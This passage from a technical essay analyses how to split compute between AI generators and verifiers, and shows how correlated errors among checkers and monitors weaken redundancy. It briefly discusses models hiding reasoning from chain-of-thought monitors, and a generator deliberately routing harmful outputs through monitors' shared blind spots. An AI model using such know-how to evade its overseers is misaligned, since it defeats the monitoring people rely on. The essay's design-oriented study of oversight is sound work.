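Here P is the number of parameters, D is the amount of stored data per token, r reflects how much the model reuses those data, and I is the number of operations the chip can perform in the time it takes to move one unit of data. The second term grows with the square of the length. For outputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, it is 10 to 1,000 times as large as the first, so the simple estimate of two operations per parameter is far too low for long reasoning.

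The second term also depends only weakly on model size. Qwen3-32B has about 53 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B but stores only 2.3 times as much data for the same text. When Sadhukhan and colleagues compared Qwen3 models on competition mathematics, they found it best to increase model size to about 14 billion parameters before using more compute for longer reasoning or more attempts. In another model family, the threshold was 7 billion. Their results for repeated attempts measure coverage, so they don't include any loss from choosing the wrong candidate.

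A smaller gap in compute between the generators would not by itself change the ranking in the running example. If the large generator used 2 units per attempt instead of 4, it would deliver 97.7% correct outputs with one check, using 2.86 units. The small generator with two checks would still do better, delivering 98.9% correct outputs with 2.74 units.

Price gaps between models vary in practice, and so does the best rule for choosing a model. On CodeContests, Iyengar found that always using the strongest model was optimal when the price per token was the same for all models or grew no faster than the square root of their size. When the price grew faster, this rule lost 0.9 percentage points. On MATH, with a simulated verifier, it lost about 12 points on average, mainly because the smallest budgets were too small for even one attempt by the 70-billion-parameter model. Three attempts by the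 8-billion-parameter model fit within the smallest budget and solved 36% of problems.

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared current models, measuring compute in dollars. They gave five cheaper models extra compute to generate several answers or revise their answers, counted the cost of every call, and compared the results with a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5. Among the cheaper models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the best result in all four kinds of task.

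| Task | Opus, one answer | Cost per task | Best cheaper plan | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 57 of 60 | $0.103 | 52 of 60 | $0.176 |
| Programming contests | 93 of 100 | $0.028 | 99 of 100 | $0.013 |
| Workflows in apps | 148 of 160 | $0.097 | 82 of 160 | $0.020 |
| Command-line tasks | 13 of 30 | $1.930 | 3 of 30 | $0.307 |

Giving Flash extra attempts was rarely better value than using Opus. In mathematics, having Flash write three answers and choose among them cost more than Opus and solved fewer problems. The same method would have cost $0.088 at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. In programming, Flash did best by answering once, and Opus also reached 99 after the experimenters supplied a missing software library. Flash remained far behind Opus in apps and on the command line. An agent's actions there change its surroundings, so the system could compare plans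 but could not discard a failed run and start again. Each model ran only once per task and method, so small differences mean little.

A model with a lower price per token can also cost more per answer. GLM-5's output tokens cost $3.20 per million and Opus's cost $20, but a single mathematics answer cost $0.175 from GLM-5 and $0.103 from Opus. At those prices, GLM-5 must have written about ten times as many tokens per answer. It solved 39 of the 60 problems.

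The mathematics results show how close the choice can be. Flash answered 46 of the 60 problems correctly at its first attempt, at $0.051 each, so Opus was about twice as expensive but had nearly six times the odds of being right. If we add the running example's check, priced at half a Flash answer, and assume that retries succeed independently, Opus with one check would deliver 98.9% right answers at $0.141, and Flash with two checks 98.7% at $0.145. Doubling the check's false acceptance rate for Opus's answers would lower Opus to 97.8% and reverse the ranking, and a change of that size is well within the range that Iyengar and Zhou and colleagues observed.

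### Paying more compute for easier monitoring

Equally capable generators can differ in how easily a monitor can tell what they are doing. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) tested how well a monitor could predict properties of a model's behavior from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Depending on the test, the reasoning had to reveal how a change to the prompt affected the answer, which steps the task required, or a property of the result such as cheating. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model at higher reasoning effort could match the capability of a larger model at low effort and be easier to monitor, but it used more compute in total.

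The amount of extra compute depends on how much longer the smaller model must reason. By the simple estimate, a model with a quarter of the parameters uses the same compute as the larger one when it generates four times as many tokens. If it needs ten times as many, it uses 2.5 times the compute, and the quadratic term in Sadhukhan and colleagues' formula would raise that further. The monitor must also read ten times as much reasoning. In the running example, with one check and the same error rates, the large generator's attempts could use at most 19% more compute before exceeding the limit of 6 units per delivery.

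OpenAI found that larger models have more control over their visible reasoning, which could help them hide something from a monitor, and that this control weakens as models reason for longer. Current models had little of this control at any size. But training a model to reason at greater length may not have the same effect as raising its effort setting. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and found that allowing longer outputs during training could reduce the gains in monitorability even as performance improved. Two models that score the same on a benchmark may still differ on harder tasks, where the smaller one may fail however long it reasons.

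## Errors that generators and checkers share

Several fallible monitors can together catch almost every harmful action if their errors are independent. Suppose each monitor misses one harmful action in five, and an action goes through only if every monitor misses it. With independent errors, two monitors would let through 4% of harmful actions, three would let through 0.8%, and five about 0.03%. Aksu's threshold theorem relies on the same multiplication of miss rates, which is invalid without independence.

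That premise can easily fail. Suppose the first monitor missed a harmful action because the agent spread it over several innocent-looking steps. The second monitor reads the same steps and will probably miss the action too, even if a different company built it.

### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several components fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

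Engineers often account for such failures with the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failure probability Q into a share β that strikes every copy at once and a remainder that strikes each copy independently. All n copies then fail with probability of about

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]^n.

Suppose a pump fails to start 1% of the time. If failures were independent, two pumps would both fail 0.01% of the time. But if 10% of each pump's failures have a shared cause that disables every pump (β = 10%), both fail 0.108% of the time, nearly 11 times as often. A third pump lowers the rate only to 0.100%. Adding identical pumps makes it less likely that they all fail independently, but it doesn't prevent the shared failures, so the rate can't fall below 0.1%.

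Now suppose that 15% of wrong outputs always fool the running example's check, while its overall false acceptance rate is still 20%. The check must then accept 5.9% of the other wrong outputs, and β is 75%, because three quarters of its false acceptances have a shared cause. The share of wrong outputs that pass k checks is

F_k = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.0588^k.

A single check performs exactly as before, so an operator who measured only its acceptance rates would see no difference. Further checks perform very differently:

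| Plan | Right among deliveries, independent errors | Right among deliveries, shared errors | Units per delivery, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small generator, one check | 95.0% | 95.0% | 1.88 |
| Small generator, two checks | 98.9% | 95.9% | 2.66 |
| Small generator, three checks | 99.8% | 95.8% | 3.49 |
| Small generator, five checks | 99.99% | 95.4% | 5.39 |
| Large generator, one check | 97.7% | 97.7% | 5.14 |

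The third check slightly lowers the share of delivered outputs that are right. Nearly all the wrong outputs that reach it always pass, so it rejects only 1.8% of the wrong outputs but 5% of the right ones. The drop assumes that the checks reject right outputs independently. If they all rejected the same right outputs, the share would level off at 96.2% instead of falling.

The large generator with one check now delivers the best outputs in the table. A second check also fits in the budget if the system skips it whenever the first one rejects, because the system accepts more wrong outputs and so retries less often. This setup uses 5.97 units, and 98.2% of the outputs it delivers are right. Even with the best number of checks, the small generator beats the large one with a single check only if fewer than about 8% of wrong outputs always fool the check. The advice to add checks before upgrading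 the generator therefore depends on the checks making independent errors. But stronger generators also make errors that are harder to catch. If the check accepted more than 36% of the large generator's wrong outputs, the small generator with two checks would be ahead again.

Shared errors also change the best way to combine verdicts. When errors were independent, requiring both of two checks to approve gave better deliveries than a majority of three. With shared errors, the majority gives 96.2% at 2.48 units and unanimity gives 95.9% at 2.52, if both stop as soon as the verdict is certain. Unanimity still blocks more correct outputs than the majority does, but it no longer catches many more wrong ones.

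These figures apply to a generator whose errors are unintentional. A generator trying to get harmful outputs past the monitors could target the 15% that always pass, and adding copies would then make no difference.

### Programs that fail together

The classic evidence about shared errors comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification and the system takes a majority vote among their outputs. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Each program then ran on a million more cases, and it failed a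 case if any of its 241 results differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

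About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at both universities made them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot to check for 180. Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than to the specification. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

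Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them, because the two circles can differ.

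Using a different tool helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same tool and 55% of pairs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs. Pairs in different languages also did so 55% of the time.

Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. But more than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and which any two good ones could outvote. Shared mistakes explain the failures that remained. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times, apparently mostly on the same 419 inputs, since no group of three failed more often than that. A random group of three contains at least two of those 18 programs 31% of the time, and 31% of 419 is almost exactly 131.

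The results of the two experiments can also be roughly compared with the beta factor. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that when one student's program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input 1.9% of the time, about 27 times the average failure rate. A similar calculation for the agents' programs gives more than 10%. Neither figure is a general estimate for people or for AI models, because both come from a single small problem and much of the second is due to one common mistake.

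### Why separate work doesn't give independent failures

Programmers who never communicate can still produce dependent failures, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, made this precise. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that people might write for a task that fail on input x. Two programs drawn independently both fail on a particular input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, this gives

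E[θ²] = p² + σ²,

where p is the average failure probability and σ² is the variance of θ across inputs. The failures are independent only if σ² is zero, which means that every input is equally hard.

The same formula applies to checks if θ is the probability that a check accepts a given wrong output. In the running example with shared errors, p² is 0.04 and σ² is 0.113, so two checks both accept 15.3% of wrong outputs. For checks of different kinds, the covariance between their values of θ replaces the variance. The covariance can be much smaller than the variance, or even negative if each check is good at catching the outputs that the other tends to miss. A second check should therefore tend to miss different outputs from the first, and it may be worth running even if its own error rate is higher.

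Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they used invented cases. In one, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause up to 10% of programs to fail. Using five versions then reduces failures about a hundredfold, while the independence formula predicts more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, rather than the five that the formula predicts. Adding versions makes failure more likely on inputs where more than half of the programs fail, so in another case, which included some of these inputs, the best number of versions was seven.

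Aksu reaches a similar limit for votes among AI models and gives a convenient way to express it. If the errors of any two voters have correlation γ, the average of n votes is as noisy as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)γ]

independent votes, which can never exceed 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. On wrong outputs, the correlation between two of the running example's checks is 0.71, so any number of them is worth at most 1.4 independent checks by this measure. The measure concerns only how much the vote varies. If the voters are more often right than wrong in every situation, a large enough vote still becomes reliable, just more slowly.

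### One good version or several ordinary ones

When versions tend to fail together, whether redundancy is worth funding still depends on how much the same money would improve a single version. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that diverse versions in parallel outperform even state-of-the-art single versions, especially where failure has serious consequences.

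Knight and Leveson's data seem to support this. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that, on average, a single program failed 698 times in a million and a vote among three failed 37 times. A single version would have to become 19 times as reliable to match three ordinary ones. The evidence from the agents' programs is weaker, because voting reduced their failures only threefold.

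Littlewood and colleagues did not accept Hatton's general conclusion, which assumes that voting helps more as the versions get better. They simulated better programming by removing the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's set. The advantage of voting first fell from 19-fold to 7-fold and then, with 15 programs removed, rose to 92-fold. In a second experiment, with 20 versions of another program, voting helped less when the versions were more reliable. It reduced failures only about twofold when they were most reliable, and 64-fold in a condition where they failed far more often. Neither experiment was designed to study this question. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can know in advance whether voting will help more or less as versions improve, so a designer has to measure it.

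Choosing the best version would have beaten both alternatives, since six of the students' programs never failed. But finding those programs takes testing, and a program with the average failure rate would pass 200 tests 87% of the time. Testing can also make the surviving versions more alike if it removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies this tradeoff between the versions' reliability and their diversity.

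In the running example, a vote of three small attempts uses 3 units and is right 89.6% of the time if the attempts fail independently. One large attempt uses 4 units and is right 90% of the time. Any overlap in the small generator's mistakes lowers the first percentage but does not affect the second.

### Asking more judges

Operators often try to improve an unreliable judge by asking several times, or asking several judges, and taking the majority. This can make accepted answers less reliable. Iyengar gives the exact condition. Let T_k and F_k be the shares of right and wrong answers that a majority of k judge calls accepts, with k odd. If the generator is right with probability p, the precision ceiling is

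pT_k / [pT_k + (1 − p)F_k].

Apart from p, this depends only on the ratio of F_k to T_k. Taking the majority of k calls therefore lowers the ceiling, compared with one call, exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1.

Extra calls do harm when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones.

A majority vote can accept more wrong answers than a single judge because it amplifies whatever most judges already believe. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of being accepted by a judge, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a very large panel accepts 60%, because it accepts every answer that more than half of its members accept. If the judges either all accept or all reject each right answer, the panel accepts no more right answers than a single judge does. With a generator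 that is right 40% of the time, the ceiling then falls from 56% to 50%. But if each right answer has a 60% chance of being accepted by a judge, the panel accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% even though the panel still accepts more wrong answers.

Real judges may or may not meet the condition. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language-model judges and treated each call as going to one of them at random. On the MATH-500 problems, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052. The rate for right answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of only 1.026, so the judges met the condition. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, compared with the roughly 15% expected if each judge had independently accepted half of the wrong answers.

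The damage was small, however. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling and the share of problems solved hardly changed. The extra calls mostly wasted compute, which matters because Iyengar counts each call as using as much compute as generating another solution.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges did not meet the condition. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 candidates per question, the share of questions solved rose by 4.8 percentage points. An operator can tell these cases apart before running a panel by comparing the two factors on a small set of graded answers.

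Different generators also tend to fail on the same problems. On 128 MATH problems, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, models from different companies, had a correlation of 0.80. On 38 of those problems, each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two raised the success rate by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures had been independent. A second generator raises coverage only if it does better than the first on the problems the first still fails, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to its value. Much larger pools also have failures in common. Of the 500 issues in SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, 26 were not resolved by any of 175 systems.

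Iyengar's planner chose somewhat worse budgets when it ignored these overlaps. On MATH, its plans fell 0.5 percentage points short of the best possible success rate when it modeled the correlations and 1.7 points short when it assumed that errors were independent.

### How similar language models are

Choosing a verifier from another company avoids most shared errors only if models from different developers make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers.

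Some of that excess comes from the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and a question with a faulty answer key makes every model that answers it correctly look wrong in the same way. For an operator, though, a tempting wrong answer leads to shared errors just as shared training data does. Suppose a judge grades answers by comparing them with its own, and is wrong on half of the questions that the generator gets wrong. If the two give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the judge accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers. If they agreed only at the random rate of 33%, it would accept 17%.

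Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models' mistakes alike. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On the smaller one, where they lacked consistent data on architecture, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 74% of their shared errors, compared with 60% for average models. Replacing two mediocre verifiers with two excellent ones from different companies may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that the two have in common.

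Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone, so raw agreement makes good models look similar. Goel and colleagues correct for this by calculating

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

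which is 0 for independent models and 1 for perfect agreement. Their version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of how much probability a model gives each option. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

They then asked nine judges to mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The effect remained after they controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65, and was generally weaker for larger judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the same questions and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. Using a different model as the judge is therefore not enough to avoid favoritism.

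These models date from 2025 or earlier, and both papers relied mainly on multiple-choice questions. The agents that Ron and colleagues tested were much newer, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and worked on a full program. Agents from different developers still made the same main mistake, which suggests that the problem persists in newer models.

### What reduces the overlap, and at what price

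Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, rather than leaving diversity to chance. In a language-model system, the main ways to do this are to check the output with a different model, a different kind of evidence, or a person.

Switching to a model from another family is the change that adds the least compute, since it need not use more than a second run of the same model. By Kim and colleagues' estimates, changing both developer and architecture on the larger leaderboard lowers how often two models of average accuracy agree when both are wrong from about 54% to 40%, which removes a third of the excess over chance. On the smaller leaderboard, changing the developer removes less than a tenth. If the overlap between the blind spots of the running example's two checks shrank by the same proportions, the share of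 the small generator's deliveries that are right would rise from 95.9% to between 96.3% and 97.1%, at about 2.7 units. This is a useful gain for almost no extra compute, but it recovers less than half of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

Tests can remove more of the overlap because they run the program instead of reading it. If the second check errs independently of the first and has the same acceptance rates, the small generator returns to 98.9%. If the system runs the second check only on outputs that pass the first, that check could use up to 3.6 units per run, about seven times as much as the ordinary one, before the plan exceeded the limit of 6. An operator can therefore choose a check with independent errors even if it uses far more compute than another copy of the first check.

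Running tests usually takes little compute, and Iyengar counts it as zero. Writing good tests takes more. If the agent that misread a specification also writes the tests, it may expect the same wrong result, and an agent that confuses the two circles would pass its own program. Knight and Leveson criticized a related shortcut, in which engineers run two versions of a program on many inputs and assume that the output is right whenever the versions agree. This comparison cannot reveal a mistake that both versions make. Repeating a fixed test suite doesn't help either, because a wrong program that passes once will pass every time.

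Human reviewers probably share fewer errors with a language-model judge than another language model does. In mathematical solutions that took many attempts, Rao and colleagues' experts found at least twice as many errors as either of two language-model judges. People also share errors with one another, as the 27 student programs showed, so a second human reviewer adds less than the first. The main obstacle to using human reviewers is price. At $60 an hour, a ten-minute review of a patch would cost $10, about a hundred times as much as a review by Claude Opus 5.5 cost in Shen and colleagues' study.

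At that price, people are more useful for measuring the overlap than for checking every output. In the running example, 5% of the outputs that pass the first check are wrong, so reviewing 400 of them would cost $4,000 and find about 20 wrong ones. The operator can run the proposed second check on those 20. If the two checks err independently, the second should accept about four, and if they share errors to the extent assumed here, it should accept about 15. Even this small sample can show whether the second check is worth adding, and the operator can reuse it to compare several candidates for the second check.

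## Measured trade-offs between solutions and verifications

To calculate how much another check would help, an operator needs the checks' error rates and the overlap between their errors, but rarely knows either well. Experiments that run the whole system avoid this problem because the measured success rate already reflects any errors the generator and verifier share. They can still mislead an operator about how efficiently a system uses compute if the comparison leaves some of that compute out.

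Experimenters often compare verification with self-consistency by giving both the same number of solutions. Singhi and colleagues show how much this overstates verification's efficiency. With 32 verifications per solution, their generative verifier needed only a quarter as many solutions to match self-consistency, but about 16 times the total compute. They allowed each verification twice the length of a solution, so by the formula C = S(1 + λV), a verified solution uses 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units of compute, while an unverified one uses 1.

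A compute-matched comparison plots accuracy against the total compute used to generate and verify solutions. At each budget, it compares the verifier with a vote among as many solutions as the same compute could generate.

### Verification and voting at equal compute

For their main experiment, Singhi and colleagues drew 128 problems at random from the MATH test set. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 256 solutions to each problem, and a fine-tuned copy of the same model verified each solution up to 32 times. To train the verifier, they had GPT-4o grade Llama's attempts at 7,500 other problems using the reference solutions, and kept only the verifications that reached the correct verdict. Each solution's score was the average probability that the verifier gave to "yes, this is correct", and the system returned the highest-scoring solution.

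Voting did better at small budgets. The verifier needed 8 times as much compute to match it. Self-consistency stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and the verifier eventually beat its best result by 3.8%, using 128 times as much compute. On 128 problems, that is a difference of at most five. Other models and problems gave the same pattern with very different ratios:

| Generator and problems | Verifier | Compute to match voting | Compute for the reported gain | Gain |
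|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | fine-tuned | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | fine-tuned | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | prompted | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | prompted | – | 256× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | fine-tuned | 16× | 256× | nearly double |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | prompted | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, needed the least extra compute. But AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students, has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5% is less than one problem.

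The ratios are large partly because voting levels off. Once self-consistency has reached its plateau, generating more solutions doesn't help, and only more verification does. Verification helped most on hard problems, where the right answer is often in the minority and loses the vote. On the hardest of MATH's five levels, the verifier improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms.

The quality of the verifier mattered as much as the number of verifications. The fine-tuned verifier used up to 16 times less compute to reach the same accuracy as a copy of the model that was only prompted. In most cases, good results still took at least 32 verifications per solution, which suggests that single verdicts were very noisy. An operator with many similar tasks may therefore do better to train a verifier once than to run an untrained one dozens of times on every solution.

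### Splitting a budget ten times as large

Singhi and colleagues also worked out how the best split changes as the budget grows. They sampled up to 128 solutions per problem and 128 verifications per solution. For each fixed number of solutions, they plotted the success rate against compute as the number of verifications rose. The highest of these curves at a given budget shows the best number of solutions for that budget. They fitted a power law to these best numbers, then repeated the procedure with the roles of solutions and verifications exchanged. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were

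S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39,

where V is the number of verifications per solution. If the budget grows tenfold, these exponents and those for two other models imply the following:

| Model | Exponents for S and V | Solutions | Verifications per solution | Generation's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57, 0.39 | ×3.7 | ×2.5 | ×0.37 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.75, 0.32 | ×5.6 | ×2.1 | ×0.56 |
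| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.69, 0.43 | ×4.9 | ×2.7 | ×0.49 |

Singhi and colleagues advise increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of verifications per solution. Nearly all of the added compute still goes to verification, because every new solution needs its own verifications and the number per solution is also rising.

Suppose that 8 solutions with 4 verifications each is the best use of 72 units. With 720 units, the exponents for Llama-3.1-8B suggest about 30 solutions with 10 verifications each. That uses only 630 units, because the two power laws were fitted separately and need not add up to the budget. An eleventh verification per solution brings the total to 690. Only 22 of the 618 added units go to generating solutions, so generation's share falls from 11% to 4%.

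The power-law fits start at one verification per solution, so they exclude the best plan at small budgets, which is to skip verification and vote on the solutions. They also describe how to scale a good split as the budget grows, but they don't give the initial split, which depends on the model and the verifier.

### Verifiers that only read

Most of a generative verifier's compute goes into writing its reasoning. A discriminative verifier skips this step and scores the solution after reading it once. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier to score solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The verifier read only the final write-up of each solution, not the long reasoning before it.

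Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took 2.0 × 10^16 operations, and scoring them added 2%. Checking each solution once with a 32-billion-parameter generative verifier added 155%. The difference in time was larger. On one graphics processor, generating the solutions took 24 minutes, scoring them took under two seconds, and verifying all of them twice with the generative verifier took 57 minutes.

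Used alone, the cheap scores were often a worse guide than a vote. They became useful when Montgomery and colleagues combined them with the vote, in two ways. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions that give the same answer and picks the answer with the largest total. The other method takes the average score of the n solutions that give an answer and subtracts a penalty for rarity,

0.5 × ln N / (n + 1),

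where N is the number of solutions in all. With 32 solutions, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.11 for one that appears 15 times. A single overrated solution therefore has little chance of winning.

| Choice among 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice, one solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Most common answer | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
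| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Average score minus penalty | 85.5% | 69.1% | 65.6% |

These combinations beat the generative verifier at every budget below 2.2 × 10^16 operations, roughly the compute of 35 solutions. Above that, extra solutions added little and the generative verifier did better. For a small budget, a score that adds 2% to the compute is the better choice. But both combinations require answers that the system can group, which works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for software patches or written proofs, where two correct outputs rarely match.

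### Ensembles of weak verifiers

An operator with many mediocre verifiers can weight them by their accuracy, as the odds rule recommends, but measuring that accuracy normally takes labeled answers. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, estimated it almost without labels. If two verifiers err independently, the probability that both accept an answer is

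pτ₁τ₂ + (1 − p)f₁f₂,

where p is the share of answers that are right. Counting how often the two agree gives one equation in their four unknown rates. Their pool of 33 reward models and language-model judges forms 528 pairs, which gives more than enough equations to estimate all the rates. The only labels needed are for p, and they took those from 1% of the questions. The method, called Weaver, also discards the least informative verifiers.

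On four sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B was right 68.4% of the time on its first attempt. With 100 answers per question, voting reached 72.2% and Weaver, which combines weighted verifier scores, reached 87.7%. At least one of the 100 answers was correct for 91.9% of questions. Weaver's gain depended on the weights, since an unweighted average of ten leading reward models reached only 69.1%. Better selection also nearly made up for using a smaller generator. Llama-3.1-8B reached 70.0% with verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters, compared with 71.6% for voting among the 70-billion-parameter model's answers.

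By Saad-Falcon and colleagues' figures, the full ensemble used roughly 35 times as much compute to verify the answers as the generator used to write them. They then trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the ensemble's scores. It kept about 98% of the ensemble's accuracy while cutting verification compute by 99.97% and total compute by about 97%. But they trained it on four fifths of each question set and tested it on the rest, so an operator should expect to train a new one for each kind of task.

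Iyengar found a more serious weakness in Weaver's published scores. Choosing the answer with the highest score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On a larger set of GPQA questions than Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported on, it gave only about 43%, less than selection with a single judge call. The independence assumption may partly explain this, because verifiers that repeat one another's mistakes look more accurate than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also saw the gains shrink as they added verifiers and attributed this to shared biases on hard questions.

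### Self-verification on a large scale

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote 200 answers to each question and checked each answer 50 times. When several answers had nearly the same average verdict, the model compared them in pairs.

| Method | AIME 2024 | LiveBench Math | LiveBench Reasoning |
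|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 of 15 | 104 of 200 | 63 of 140 |
| Vote among 200 | 4 of 15 | 118 of 200 | 75 of 140 |
| Vote among 1,000 | 3 of 15 | 120 of 200 | 73 of 140 |
| 200 answers, 50 checks each | 8 of 15 | 135 of 200 | 97 of 140 |

The vote among 200 answers is not a fair comparison because it uses far less compute. If a check is as long as an answer, the checked system uses 10,200 units and the vote uses 200. For AIME, Zhao and colleagues also held a vote among 10,000 answers, which uses nearly as much compute as the checked system, and it did no better than a vote among 50. Verification therefore did better at nearly equal compute, but on only 15 questions and in a single run. Singhi and colleagues' results also favor verification at budgets this large.

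On one problem, only one of 200 answers was right and 124 gave the same wrong result, so a majority vote would have failed. The checks gave the right answer an average score of 98%, compared with 36% for the common wrong answer and 76% for the best-rated wrong one. VentureBeat estimated that each AIME question took about 130 million tokens and cost $650, or $12 if the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did the checking.

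Zhao and colleagues also found that checks became more accurate as the number of answers rose, even on questions where at least one answer was already right. They attribute this to larger pools being more likely to contain a right answer with clear, complete reasoning, which is easier to verify. Others found the reverse. Montgomery and colleagues found that picking the highest-scoring solution fell further behind voting as solutions were added. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* and found that verifier-guided search eventually did worse than plain repeated sampling.

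A result from Iyengar helps reconcile these findings. As the number of candidates grows, best-of-N's success rate approaches the share of top-scoring outputs that are right, and how well the verifier scores everything else stops mattering. Suppose a verifier gives 58% of outputs a low score, 40% a high score and 2% a perfect score, and that 25% of the low-scoring outputs, 90% of the high-scoring ones and 50% of the perfect-scoring ones are right. The system succeeds 52% of the time with one candidate, 82% with five, 71% with 32 and 53% with 128, because a large pool almost certainly contains an output with a perfect score, and half of those outputs are wrong. Gemini's top verdicts must have been more reliable than the verdicts below them. An operator can check whether a verifier has this property by testing it on labeled answers before generating a large pool.

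### Planning from a labeled pilot

The best split depends on the model, the verifier and the budget, so Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, starts with a pilot in which each generator makes several attempts, usually 32, at tasks with known answers. SPLIT records which attempts were right and which the verifier accepted. It then estimates how task difficulty varies, how often different generators fail on the same tasks, the verifier's true and false acceptance rates, and how often repeated verdicts on the same output agree.

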